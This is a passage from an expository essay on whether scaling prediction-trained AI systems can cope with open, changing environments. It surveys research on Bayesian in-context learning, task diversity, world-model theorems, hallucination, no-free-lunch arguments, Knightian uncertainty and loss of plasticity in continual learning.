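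### How prediction leads to Bayesian updating

Suppose the training sequences come from many hidden sources. For each sequence, chance picks a source $s$ with probability $P(s)$, and that source produces the items one by one. The predictor sees the history so far, $h$, and gives a probability $q(x)$ to each possible next item $x$. Its average penalty after that history is

$$\sum_x P(x \mid h)\,[-\log q(x)] = H(h) + \sum_x P(x \mid h)\log\frac{P(x \mid h)}{q(x)}$$

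$H(h)$ is the penalty that would remain even if the predictor knew the true frequencies, so it depends only on the data. The last sum is never negative, and it is zero only when $q(x)$ equals $P(x \mid h)$ for every $x$. The best predictor therefore gives exactly those probabilities. By the ordinary rules of probability, they are

$$P(x \mid h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\,P(x \mid s,h), \qquad P(s \mid h) \propto P(h \mid s)\,P(s)$$

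This is Bayesian updating, with the sources as the hypotheses. Nobody told the predictor that there were sources or how to update.

A small example shows why this happens. Take 1,000 training sequences, half from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and half from one that lands heads 10% of the time. On average, 450 of the first kind and 50 of the second begin with heads. A second head follows in 405 of the 450 and 5 of the 50, so after one head, the next toss is heads in 410 cases out of 500, or 0.82. A predictor that only matches this frequency gives the same answer as a Bayesian who raises the weight on the first coin from 0.5 to 0.9. Predicting 0.82 gives an average penalty of 0.68 bits. The penalty would be 0.72 bits for assuming the first coin is in use and predicting 0.9, and 1 bit for ignoring the evidence and predicting 0.5.

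The derivation makes the predictor Bayesian only with respect to the sources it trained on. Suppose its input is now 20 tosses of a fair coin, which was not among those sources, and 12 are heads. Of the two coins it trained on, this result favours the heads-heavy one by 6,561 to 1, so it predicts heads with probability 0.90 when the true probability is 0.50. More training on the same two coins would bring it closer to that wrong answer. As with the swapped coin, the remedy is to train on a wider range of sources. The case for scaling therefore needs either training data so broad that little falls outside it, or networks that generalise beyond what the derivation guarantees.

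Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out this account for networks with a memory. They describe the result as *amortised* inference, because training does the computationally demanding work of deriving how to update, and afterwards the network only has to run. Its memory comes to hold sufficient statistics, which summarise the history while keeping everything relevant to the prediction. For the two coins, the number of heads minus the number of tails is enough. The account covers both predictors and agents that choose actions, as long as the task belongs to the class they trained on.

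In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested whether trained networks behave like ideal Bayesian agents. They used prediction tasks and bandit tasks (repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs) for which they could calculate the ideal behaviour. The trained agents behaved much like the ideal ones. To compare their inner workings, the researchers checked whether one could approximately simulate the other, and found that their computational structure was similar. Unlike open environments, these tasks were simple enough to have a known ideal solution.

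*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports later experiments with small transformers, measuring the squared difference between a transformer's predictions and those of the ideal Bayesian. The difference generally shrank as the number of training prompts rose from 500 to 2,000 and as the prompts became longer. In a much longer run, with 64 new samples at each of 200,000 steps, the transformer followed the Bayesian curve almost exactly.

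Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, argue in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that a predictor trained on an ever wider range of data would approach the ideal predictor inside AIXI, whose hypothesis class contains every computable environment. On this view, pre-training on internet text would be a resource-limited approximation of that predictor, improving with scale. Adding planning and decision-making would give a general agent.

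They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They leave open how far reinforcement learning and today's agent software supply the planning, and they list continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning among the weaknesses of current models. The gap between the limit and any finite model also matters in unfamiliar situations. AIXI includes the fair coin and the lying caller by definition, but a language model has them only if its data and training happened to instil them.

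### Whether language models update as Bayesians

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that ordinary internet text provides meta-learning that nobody planned. The text isn't sorted into sequences from known sources, but documents play a similar role. A biography, for example, stays on one subject in one style, so a model that predicts it well has to infer what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a *concept*. On this account, when a prompt contains several worked examples, the model infers the concept they share and continues accordingly.

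The experiments tested the idea on a small artificial dataset with long-range coherence of this kind. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older network design, learned in context from it. The experiments also reproduced some oddities of large models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples and cases where giving no examples worked better than giving a few. Larger models learned better in context than smaller ones, even when both had the same pre-training penalty. This supports the view that size helps, but it complicates Gwern's argument, which infers ability from the penalty.

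Later work relaxed the assumptions. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes an analysis that divides the error into a part from imperfect meta-learning and a part from not yet knowing the current task. For one idealised family of sources, the bound on the in-context error is $\log(N)/\tau$, where $N$ is the number of components in the mixture and $\tau$ is the length of the context. Going from a thousand components to a million doubles the logarithm, so doubling the context length keeps the bound the same. This is encouraging for scaling because a learner can consider many more possibilities without needing proportionally more evidence to choose among them. The bound still assumes that the current source belongs to the mixture.

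Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the Bayesian account on actual language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They checked the *martingale property*, which requires a learner's predictions to stay the same on average as it imagines data it has not yet seen. Suppose a learner that starts out treating every bias of a coin as equally likely has seen 3 heads in 4 tosses. It predicts heads with probability 2/3. Another head would raise this to 5/7 and a tail would lower it to 4/7. The average of 5/7 and 4/7, weighted by the predicted chances of a head (2/3) and a tail (1/3), is again 2/3. Every Bayesian learner must satisfy this property when the order of the data carries no information, but the language models violated it, according to the summary in *AutoElicit* (2024). Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

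A reasoner can fail the condition about order and still be reasoning correctly. Suppose a Bayesian knows that the current coin lands heads nine times in ten, but thinks there is a one-in-ten chance before each toss that somebody will swap it for a coin of unknown bias. She gives heads a probability of 0.86 on the next toss and about 0.82 on the one after. Her expectations drift, so she would fail the test, but the drift is correct because the coin may change. A model trained on text, where subjects and styles do change, could fail for a similar reason. But if the prompt makes clear that the source is fixed, continuing to drift is an error. The result therefore counts against treating a language model as a reliable Bayesian on plain statistical data, but it doesn't rule out that the model approximates Bayesian updating over a broader and messier set of hypotheses.

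### How much variety it takes

Whether a network can go beyond the tasks it was trained on depends partly on how many there were. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The transformer saw pairs of inputs and outputs and had to predict the output for a new input. Each output was the weighted sum of the eight inputs plus random noise. The researchers varied the number of weight lists used in training from a handful to about a million, then tested the network on lists it had never seen.

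They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first is limited to the lists used in training and is the optimal predictor from the derivation above. The second is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that here amounts to Bayesian inference over every possible list. With few training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first predictor. It applied the training lists to new tasks and did badly. At around $2^{14}$ (about 16,000) training tasks, its behaviour shifted towards ridge regression, and it could solve new tasks nearly as well as that method.

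This helps the case for scaling, because the network solved new tasks after training on a tiny fraction of the possible ones. But it did so by departing from the training optimum, since a perfect optimiser would have stuck to the training lists, however many there were. The network generalised because of whatever makes a real network learn a simple general rule instead of a very long list, and the derivation does not account for it.

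Gwern offers an explanation of how more data could lead a network to learn general methods. He argues that networks pick up whatever is quickest to learn. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so when it is trained on a small sample, it memorises them. When the data contain far more sums than it can store, the general method becomes the easier way to predict them. He points to the same pattern in CoinRun and Procgen, computer games whose levels are generated by a program. Agents trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to manage levels they had never seen.

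In all of these cases, the new tasks belonged to the same family as the old ones. The regression tasks had new weights but always used a weighted sum, and the game tasks were new levels of the same game. If the relation had become a curve, ridge regression and the transformer that imitated it would both have made wrong predictions. A defender of scaling can answer that training on many families of task should likewise push the network towards a method that covers families it has not seen. That is plausible, and Amodei expects it from broader reinforcement learning, but we can't infer from a threshold found for one family how many families would be needed.

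### An agent that learns new tasks in minutes

Google DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agent Team, 2023), was an early attempt to train an agent on many kinds of task. AdA acts in a simulated three-dimensional world called XLand. Each task combines a landscape, objects, a goal and rules for what happens when objects touch. For instance, bringing a pyramid to a sphere might turn both into a cube that the agent needs. Some rules can be hidden, so the agent has to find them by experiment. The team counts more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks.

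AdA gets several trials at each task. The world resets between trials but the agent's memory does not, so what it learns in the first trial can help in the second. The team used reinforcement learning to train the agent to do well across the whole series of trials, with an automatic curriculum that kept choosing tasks at the edge of its ability. After training, the team froze the weights and gave AdA tasks it had never seen. It tried combinations of objects and then used what it had found. On a set of hand-designed tasks, it improved within minutes, over a few trials, about as fast as human players.

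Larger networks adapted better, and so did those with a longer memory. Greater size helped most when the training tasks were also rich enough, which fits the regression result. Gwern quotes the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick making a stronger claim about earlier work of this kind. Botvinick says meta-learning "is going to happen", whatever the architecture, if a system has memory, reinforcement learning shapes what the memory does, and the system trains on a series of related tasks.

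AdA is the clearest demonstration from that period that training at scale can produce adaptation to hidden rules. Its task space, XLand, was enormous but not open in the sense used here, because people wrote the templates for every rule and each rule stayed fixed through all the trials of a task. As in chess, there were too many possibilities to examine, but all of them were defined in advance. AdA's adaptation was also not emergent in the strict sense, since it was a training target.

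Since then, developers have applied much of the recipe to language models. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training, often on synthetic reinforcement learning tasks, have begun to use as much computation as pre-training, or more. This training combines practice in many environments, like AdA's, with the broad knowledge a model gains from predicting text. However, Genewein and colleagues say current models still struggle with some skills, including robust decision-making in interactive environments, and they expect human-level AI to require some further developments, such as continual learning.

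### What a robust agent must have learned

A different kind of support comes from theorems about any agent that performs well enough, however it was built. If such an agent must contain a model of its environment, then training for performance would have to produce that model. This would answer, in principle, Sutton's complaint that language models predict what people would say rather than what will happen.

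In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt consider an agent that has to make good decisions under many changes to its environment. For example, someone might use a barometer to decide whether to take an umbrella. As long as nothing interferes, they only need to know that a falling needle goes with rain. If somebody sets the needle by hand, relying on it can lead to the wrong choice. To choose well under every such interference, the agent has to treat the needle as an effect of air pressure, not a cause of rain.

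Richens and Everitt prove a general version of this. If an agent makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices under those changes. The reconstruction is exact if the agent's decisions are optimal.

The proof assumes a finite set of variables and a decision that affects the payoff but not the other variables the payoff depends on, as taking an umbrella does not affect the rain. The environment may change, but only through interventions on variables already in the model. The theorem also takes as given the policy that the agent follows under each change. It does not cover how the agent detects the change, which may be most of the difficulty in an open environment.

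Richens, Everitt and two colleagues proved a related theorem in 2025 for agents that pursue goals over many steps. In the proof, an observer offers the agent pairs of goals and infers its expectations from its choices. Suppose a door opens on 70 per cent of attempts. The agent may aim either for the door to open at most $k$ times in 100 attempts or for it to open more than $k$ times. A competent agent will choose "more than $k$" when $k$ is 50 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 90. It switches near 70, which reveals the probability it is acting on. By repeating this for every action in every state, the observer can recover an approximate model of how the environment responds. The model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more reliable and can handle longer goals. An agent that looks only one step ahead need not have such a model.

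This theorem requires a stationary environment, one whose probabilities stay fixed. It also assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent can see the full state, and that it can get from any state to any other. So the theorem does not apply directly where the rules change without notice, though one could treat a changing rule as part of a larger state if one could list the ways it might change.

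Both theorems establish that an agent with certain abilities must have learned a model of the world. A defender of scaling can use them to answer the charge that prediction and reward could never produce such a model, because any training that produced those abilities would also have produced the model. But the theorems leave open whether a larger network trained on more data will ever gain those abilities.

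### Whether abilities appear suddenly

If scale does produce the ability to cope with the unfamiliar, that ability might appear gradually or suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected tasks, including some kinds of arithmetic, on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. These results gave people hope that scale could still produce a missing ability, even if larger models had so far shown no improvement at it.

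Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right half the time will produce a perfect answer about once in a thousand attempts. If its accuracy on each token rises to 90 per cent, it will get the whole answer right 35 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent accuracy, it will do so 90 per cent of the time. Steady improvement on each token therefore looks like a sudden leap in the score. When they switched to measures that gave partial credit, much of the suddenness disappeared.

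The disagreement has since narrowed but not ended. Genewein and colleagues accept that at least some of the apparent jumps may be artefacts of measurement, but they still list emergent new abilities among the main uncertainties about further scaling. The artefact explanation has limits in practice. A robot that must get ten steps right to leave a burning building fails if it gets only nine right, so the jump in ability is real for its owner, even if an engineer who measured single steps could have predicted it.

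Smooth improvement would help forecasters more than it would help either side of the argument about scale. It can still level off before a system copes with unfamiliar situations, and researchers can extrapolate it only for tasks they have thought to measure. To forecast performance in an open environment, they would need tasks that stay unfamiliar as the models grow, which is hard to guarantee for models trained on most of the public internet. Sutton similarly complained to Patel that nobody really knows what information these models have already taken in, so it is hard to tell whether they have generalised at all.

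## The case that a system trained on a closed world cannot get there

Critics argue that an open world will always contain situations for which a system is unprepared, even if broad training data leaves few of them, as defenders of scaling expect. They argue that a system that learns by extending past data will fail in those situations, whatever its size.

### Xu's open-world argument

Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, makes this case about hallucination, which is when a language model produces fluent but false statements. His argument can be set out in five steps:

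1. A language model is a learned mapping from input text to output text.
2. Its training data cannot cover every possible input, so it has to generalise from the cases it has seen. Nobody could write out every sum, for example.
3. Generalisation is reliable only where the regularities in past data continue to hold.
4. In an open world, where space, time and tasks have no limit, nothing guarantees that they will.
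5. Some generalisations will therefore be wrong, and more data from the past cannot prevent this.

Xu borrows an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. A farmer feeds a turkey at the same time every day, and the turkey concludes that he always will. Then one day the farmer slaughters it. Another hundred days of feeding would only have made the turkey more confident, just as the coin learner adjusted more slowly when it had a longer record of the old coin.

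Xu accepts that more data helps where past regularities carry over. He cites a proof by Suzuki and colleagues that, in that case, enough good data and suitable algorithms can make the probability of hallucination arbitrarily small. He objects only to assuming that past regularities carry over in general.

Bowen Xu also rejects an easier argument for his conclusion, an earlier proof by a different Xu and two colleagues. That proof assumes a world whose correct answers always differ from the model's. He compares this to a tester who asks for 1 + 1 and insists the answer is 3 when the model says 2, then insists it is 4 once the model has learned to say 3. Every learner would fail such a test, so failing it is not evidence of a flaw specific to language models.

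### Two kinds of hallucination

Xu separates two kinds of hallucination. In Type I, the model contradicts something in its own training data. Developers can in principle correct every such error, because the data contain a finite number of facts. In Type II, the model generalises wrongly to a case absent from the data. Xu puts errors caused by a changing world in a separate category, so he considers a model that names Chang'an as the capital of China out of date rather than hallucinating. This last distinction matters little in an open environment, where a system has to cope with both outdated knowledge and wrong generalisations.

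A model could avoid many errors by answering "I don't know", and Xu recommends this for questions that have no solution or that nobody could compute. But this does not solve Type II. Suppose a system has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself. The answer to 1 × 2 is not in its records, but people would expect the system to work it out. A system that declined every question outside its records would be just a database. Any system that does more has to generalise, and will sometimes do so wrongly. Xu adds that training a second model to catch the first one's errors does not remove the problem, because the second model also has to judge cases unlike those it trained on.

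This rules out a perfect filter, but an imperfect one can still be useful. Suppose a model answers 1,000 unfamiliar questions and gets 100 wrong. A detector withholds 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the right ones. Of the 830 answers that remain, 20 are wrong, which lowers the error rate from 10 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. In an open world, nobody can promise that the detector will do as well on the next kind of question, but human editors have the same limitation.

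### What inevitable error proves

The step from "nothing guarantees success" to "errors will occur" also requires the premise that unfamiliar cases keep coming. If a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each new case, and the cases are independent, its chance of handling 10,000 of them without a mistake is about 1 in 22,000. It is practically certain to make an error, yet it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The conclusion would be equally true of a system that was wrong nine times in ten. The argument therefore shows only that the error rate is above zero, which is not enough to distinguish a good reasoner from a bad one.

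Xu extends the conclusion to people, who misremember events they lived through and for centuries inferred from limited observation that the Earth was the centre of the universe. He recommends tolerating such errors, since generalising is impossible without them. He also recommends building systems that keep revising their beliefs and whose mistakes people can understand.

If humans inevitably make errors too, the inevitability of error cannot show that machines are unable to reason well under uncertainty. Good reasoning even requires some errors. A forecaster who correctly assigns a 70 per cent chance to many events will see about three in ten of them fail to happen. Wang's definition of intelligence also allows for error, because its test is whether an adjustment was reasonable given past experience. The case against scaled systems needs evidence that they go wrong far more often than people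 in unfamiliar conditions, stay confident when they should not, or fail to recover afterwards.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Xu supports his argument with the "no free lunch" theorem, which Goldfeder and colleagues also cited against the idea of general intelligence. The name covers several related results. David Wolpert published the version for learning from examples in 1996. In this version, a learner sees some cases with their labels and has to predict the labels of the rest. Wolpert proved that if every possible labelling is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on the unseen cases, which is 50 per cent when there are two labels.

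The turkey illustrates why. Each day it is either fed or not, so there are 16 possible records of four days. Exactly two of them begin with three days of food, and only one of those two has food on the fourth day. Predicting food and predicting no food are therefore each right for one record. The same holds after any other first three days, so over all 16 records neither prediction does better than a guess. Longer records do not help, because each beginning still has two equally likely continuations.

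The result depends entirely on treating all the records as equally likely. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that this means assuming a world of noise. They measure structure by the length of the shortest program that produces the data, the same quantity that Legg and Hutter used to weight environments. Of all strings of zeros and ones of a given length, at most 1 in 512 can be shortened by 10 bits or more. An average over all possible datasets is therefore almost entirely over datasets with no pattern to learn. Real datasets do have patterns. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several image and tabular datasets far below the size that random labels would need.

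They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns. In one experiment they built number sequences from short formulas. For example, if $i$ is the position counted from zero, the formula $(2+i)\times i$ gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences more probability than smaller versions did. Even untrained networks with random weights produced simple sequences more often than chance would. In another test, they arranged data from tables, including airline delays, into pictures with no visual structure, and networks designed for images still learned to classify the data.

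A single learner can therefore do well on a wide range of real problems, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt this. But Goldblum and colleagues treat failure on cases that differ from the training data as a separate question. A preference for simplicity does not prevent such failures and can cause them. The simplest continuation of a long run of 1s is another 1, so a turkey with exactly the right general bias would still have expected to be fed as usual.

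The turkey would have done better with records of earlier flocks. This supports using broad data, because an event that is unprecedented in one turkey's life may be routine in the history of farming. Broad data can make many more situations familiar, but Xu is right that some will still be unfamiliar.

### Rules that change in the middle of a game

*Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski, 2024) argues that the real world is open and non-stationary, with probabilities that change over time. It says reinforcement learning researchers usually use "openness" to mean a series of fixed environments that do not differ dramatically. Economists use the word for a harder condition, in which new events have no statistical relationship to earlier ones.

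They define a game of Knightian uncertainty as one in which any of the following can change abruptly at any point:

- the transitions, which determine what happens after each move
- the rewards
- the actions available to the player
- the observations the player receives

Their example is a game of chess in which the rook suddenly begins to move like a bishop. From the corner of an empty board, it can now reach 7 squares, all of one colour, instead of 14. A player who had traded pieces to reach king and rook against a lone king, normally a win, would now have a draw, because a king and bishop cannot force checkmate. Samothrakis and colleagues conclude that what a trained agent had learned about which moves to make and which positions are good would no longer apply, and that the agent would need extensive retraining at best. In a more extreme case, an agent that has learned only backgammon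 must suddenly play checkers with the pieces left on the board.

The definition includes some games that are not Knightian. Suppose the rook has a 1 per cent chance of changing its move on each turn, and the agent has trained on thousands of such games. The transitions change abruptly, but to this agent the change is just another chance event. Samothrakis and colleagues mention a further condition alongside the definition, that the agent does not know which games are possible, and this condition is what makes a game Knightian. Whether a game meets it depends on the agent's history as much as on the game, so a rule change that is routine for one system could be one that another cannot anticipate.

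Taken literally, the economists' idea of openness describes a completely unpredictable world, to which people could not adapt either. But when the rook changes, the board, the order of turns, the other pieces and the aim of checkmate stay the same. A human player copes by revising one belief and keeping the rest. The problem for a machine is to revise only what has become false.

Samothrakis and colleagues doubt that neural networks learn the reusable abstractions this would take. As evidence, they trained two standard methods, a small neural network and one built from decision trees, on points from a regular pattern with a wide gap in the middle. On new points outside the gap, both had a mean squared error of about 0.01. Inside the gap, the error was 0.29 for the network and 0.42 for the trees, although a person would arguably fill in the pattern at a glance. A method that searches for a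 formula would also have succeeded, but such searches become infeasible as the number of inputs grows.

The experiment shows that training a small network on one pattern does not ensure that it will continue the pattern correctly. It does not test the scaling hypothesis, under which a large model trained on thousands of patterns would recognise this one. Samothrakis and colleagues proposed harder tests for that purpose, in which an agent trained on chess variants must play poker or backgammon after seeing only five to ten demonstration games.

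### Why practice at adapting may not be enough

Training on many tasks can teach a system to adapt to hidden rules, as it did with Google DeepMind's AdA. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) object in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that such meta-learning only moves the closed-world assumption from individual tasks to the distribution of tasks, which researchers still choose. After enough training, an ideal agent handles a new task by acting in ways that reveal which kind of task it is and then carrying out a solution it has already learned, so success never requires it to acquire a skill that its training did not cover.

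In their example, an agent foraging for mushrooms has learned to separate edible from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. It then finds an unknown species whose measurements fall among those of the edible ones. A network that generalises smoothly will classify it as food, while a sensible forager would leave it alone because it is new. The agent must also decide how to respond to the novelty, since refusing an unknown mushroom is wise when there is other food but may be fatal when there is none.

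Lehman and colleagues also argue that training can make a system more fragile. An airline that optimised for ordinary conditions would give its planes just enough fuel to reach their destinations, because extra fuel adds weight and is useful only when something unexpected happens. Optimising for a list of conditions as if it were complete tends to remove such slack, and a more powerful optimiser will remove it more thoroughly. This is a reason to think scaling could do harm as well as good, though developers can reduce the harm by training on conditions in which reserves matter.

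These arguments concern what training rewards, but a network can learn more than that. Raventós and colleagues' regression networks, for instance, learned a general method even though memorising the training tasks would have scored better. Lehman and colleagues do not claim that machines are incapable of more. They point to biological evolution, which has no foresight and assigns no probabilities, yet produced zebra mussels that travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and outcompeted native species. They think researchers may do better by scaling simpler algorithms that make fewer assumptions. They also call the failures of current models "a moving target". They object to how the field frames its problems, and allow that a great deal of computation may be part of the answer.

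Kriuk, an independent author, is more categorical. He compares scale to a very long pier that extends reach without crossing the gap, which is what he means by "broader narrow intelligence". He also says that the human effort put into choosing data, designing rewards and tuning for safety has grown along with the models. Like his count of settings, this effort measures dependence on engineers more than the ability to cope with surprise. His conclusion further assumes that enough breadth never turns into an ability to adapt, which is the point the two sides dispute.

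### Theories that run ahead of the data

Another criticism starts from how people make discoveries. *Theory Is All You Need* (Felin and Holweg, 2024) argues that language models extend past data, whereas people form theories that the data do not yet support and then look for the evidence. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch between data and belief "data-belief asymmetry". In the usual account of rationality, belief should be proportional to evidence, but they think new knowledge often begins with a belief that goes beyond the evidence.

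In "Theory Is All You Need", Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg imagine a language model in 1633 trained on everything written up to then. It would reject Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun, because centuries of texts supported the opposite view. It might well endorse the astrology of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, which was popular among the educated. Felin and Holweg conclude that such a model cannot tell a belief that is ahead of its time from one that is false.

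A model predicts what follows a particular context, so a prompt written in the manner of Copernicus would produce a Copernican continuation. The thought experiment wrongly assumes that a model repeats whatever is most frequent in its data. Reinforcement learning can also favour a rare correct answer over a common wrong one, if something checks the answers. In 1633 that check would have had to come from observation, and Galileo had looked through a telescope. The thought experiment therefore partly compares someone who can gather new evidence with a reader who cannot, and it counts against a model that only predicts text more than against an agent that can run experiments.

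Their longer example is powered flight. In 1888, the scientist Joseph LeConte noted that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly and concluded that a flying machine was impossible, and Lord Kelvin agreed. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896, and Samuel Langley failed in public nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded in 1903. The Wrights broke the problem into lift, propulsion and steering. They studied how birds position their wings in a turn, tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel they built, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures overstated lift.

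Felin and Holweg say that the evidence was firmly against flight and that no rational Bayesian should have believed in it. But a Bayesian can try a project without believing it will succeed. If success would be worth 1,000 times the cost of the attempt, a 1 per cent chance of success makes the expected payoff ten times the cost. They also admit to choosing an example in which the unlikely belief turned out to be true. Many other people held improbable beliefs just as firmly and were wrong, and Felin and Holweg concede that it is hard to tell the two groups apart in advance.

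The part of the case that survives these objections concerns where hypotheses come from. LeConte and the Wrights both looked at birds, but LeConte asked how much they weighed, while the Wrights asked how their wings worked. More measurements of weight would not have suggested the second question. The Wrights had the advantage because they used an explanation to decide which data to collect, and Bayes' rule does not account for where such an explanation comes from.

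Lehman and colleagues quote the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who argue in *Radical Uncertainty* that nobody could discuss the chances of the wheel being invented before it existed: "To identify a probability of inventing the wheel is to invent the wheel." The economist Milton Friedman had held instead that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply with the example of a caveman who tries to estimate the year in which somebody will invent the graphics chip, without having the concept of a computer.

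Someone who reasons with probabilities can prudently reserve some weight for "something I have not thought of". But this catch-all hypothesis gives no definite probability to any particular observation, so Bayes' rule cannot update it in the ordinary way. It can justify caution but does not indicate what will happen.

*Radical Uncertainty in Decision Theory*, Ciucci's lecture slides on the book, relates the distinction between puzzles and mysteries to small worlds. Puzzles belong to small worlds and have solutions that can be found using probability. Mysteries are real-world problems for which probability is not enough. One source of mystery is that beliefs affect behaviour, so a widely trusted forecast can change the events it describes.

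For such problems, Kay and King recommend plans that would hold up in many futures, like the airline's spare fuel. NYU Stern's online summary of their book, *Radical Uncertainty*, concludes that the limits of certainty demonstrate the power of human judgment over artificial intelligence. That does not follow, because a lack of sound probabilities for most critical decisions would limit people too, and a machine could also prefer such plans. The claim that people choose them better needs separate evidence.

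### New hypotheses from old parts

Defenders of scaling reply to the argument from new hypotheses that a language model may be able to combine familiar ideas into explanations that were not in its training data. A model may never have trained on a sequence in which the person calling out coin tosses lies on every third one, but its training data covers liars, coins and things that happen every third time. If it can combine these in context when the results look odd, it can form that hypothesis. With 1,000 such ideas and three places to fill, there are a billion combinations, so the model's hypothesis class may be vastly larger than the set of explanations it was trained on.

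Felin and Holweg grant that language models have "compositional novelty" but describe it as finding new ways of saying the same thing. That description does not fit the lying caller, because the new hypothesis predicts different tosses from the old one. It is also unclear whether human invention is a different kind of novelty. The Wrights' theory drew on birds' wings, the records of earlier pioneers and wind-tunnel tests. Felin and Holweg limit their comparison to AI as it stood in 2024 and accept that future systems might reproduce the reasoning they describe.

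The reply works only if the system already has the concepts it needs. The caveman has none of the concepts needed to design a graphics chip, and to reach relativity Newton would have had to give up the assumption that speeds simply add. People eventually got past both limits, but it took many of them, over generations, with new instruments and many failed attempts. Whether a trained network could create a missing concept, rather than rearrange the ones it has, is a harder question than whether it can handle a lying caller.

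Many of the billion combinations will also be useless. The preference for simplicity that Goldblum and colleagues found would help rank them, as long as the true explanation can be stated briefly using the available parts. But the system must first detect that its current explanations are failing, or nothing will prompt it to search for others. Several combinations will often fit the same tosses, and telling them apart may require an action, such as asking to see the coin.

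Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer can do only a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it cannot run many simple algorithms that would generalise well. Writing out intermediate steps allows more computation, but only up to the length of its context. A hypothesis the model forms in context is also lost when the context ends, unless the system saves it in a note or retains it through continual learning.

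## The case that scale needs additions

Losing a hypothesis when the context ends is a specific fault that might have a specific remedy. Many researchers accept that a model can get much of what it needs for an open environment by learning to predict broad data, but they think certain parts are missing and that a bigger model will not supply them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, calls these people "paradigm shift advocates". Some expect better network designs to be enough, while others expect a more radical break with current methods.

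Three of the proposed additions bear directly on uncertainty: continual learning, experience that the system chooses for itself, and a way to represent ignorance.

### A world larger than the agent

*Continual learning* means that a system keeps learning during use, with lasting effect, without losing earlier abilities. One argument for it is Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis*, the idea that the world always exceeds the agent's capacity. An agent that cannot store everything does best by keeping what it needs now and replacing it as conditions change.

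Suppose a weather forecaster can store only one number, the chance of rain. Rain falls on 80 per cent of days in the winter half of the year and 20 per cent in the summer half. If the forecaster can never change the number, the best choice is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster can relearn the number each season, the error falls to 0.16 once the number matches that season's rate, with no extra memory.

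A forecaster that could store two numbers and a calendar would also reach 0.16, and it would never have to relearn anything. Extra capacity can therefore replace continual learning when a model can hold all the regularities that matter. According to the hypothesis, no real agent can hold them all.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes judging agents by their average error over an infinite horizon, subject to a limit on capacity. An agent that learned a great deal in its first year and then stopped would do badly by this standard if the world kept changing. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, object that capacity limits imposed by hand can be arbitrary and may reduce the benefit of making the agent bigger. In their setting, the agent is limited because it is part of its environment, so the limit applies whatever the agent's size.

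An agent is smaller than the world, so it has to leave parts of the world out, but those parts may not be important. A simpler argument is that a model whose training ended in 2025 has no record of what happened in 2026, however large it is.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton (2024), found that the obvious remedy, continuing to train the model on new data, gradually stops working with standard methods. They distinguish *loss of plasticity*, a declining ability to learn anything new, from *catastrophic forgetting*, which is poor performance on old material after learning something new.

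Their first test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired its 1,000 categories to make about half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses, and trained a network on one task after another. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score would mean the network was learning less well. On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88 per cent of new images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little or no better than a linear network, which can only weight its inputs and add them up.

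In a second test, a network learned to recognise 5 categories of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. The researchers kept training it on the old categories, so forgetting could not explain any decline. At each stage they compared it with a fresh network trained on the same categories. Earlier training helped at first but hurt after 40 categories, and by the end the old network's accuracy was 5 per cent below the fresh one's.

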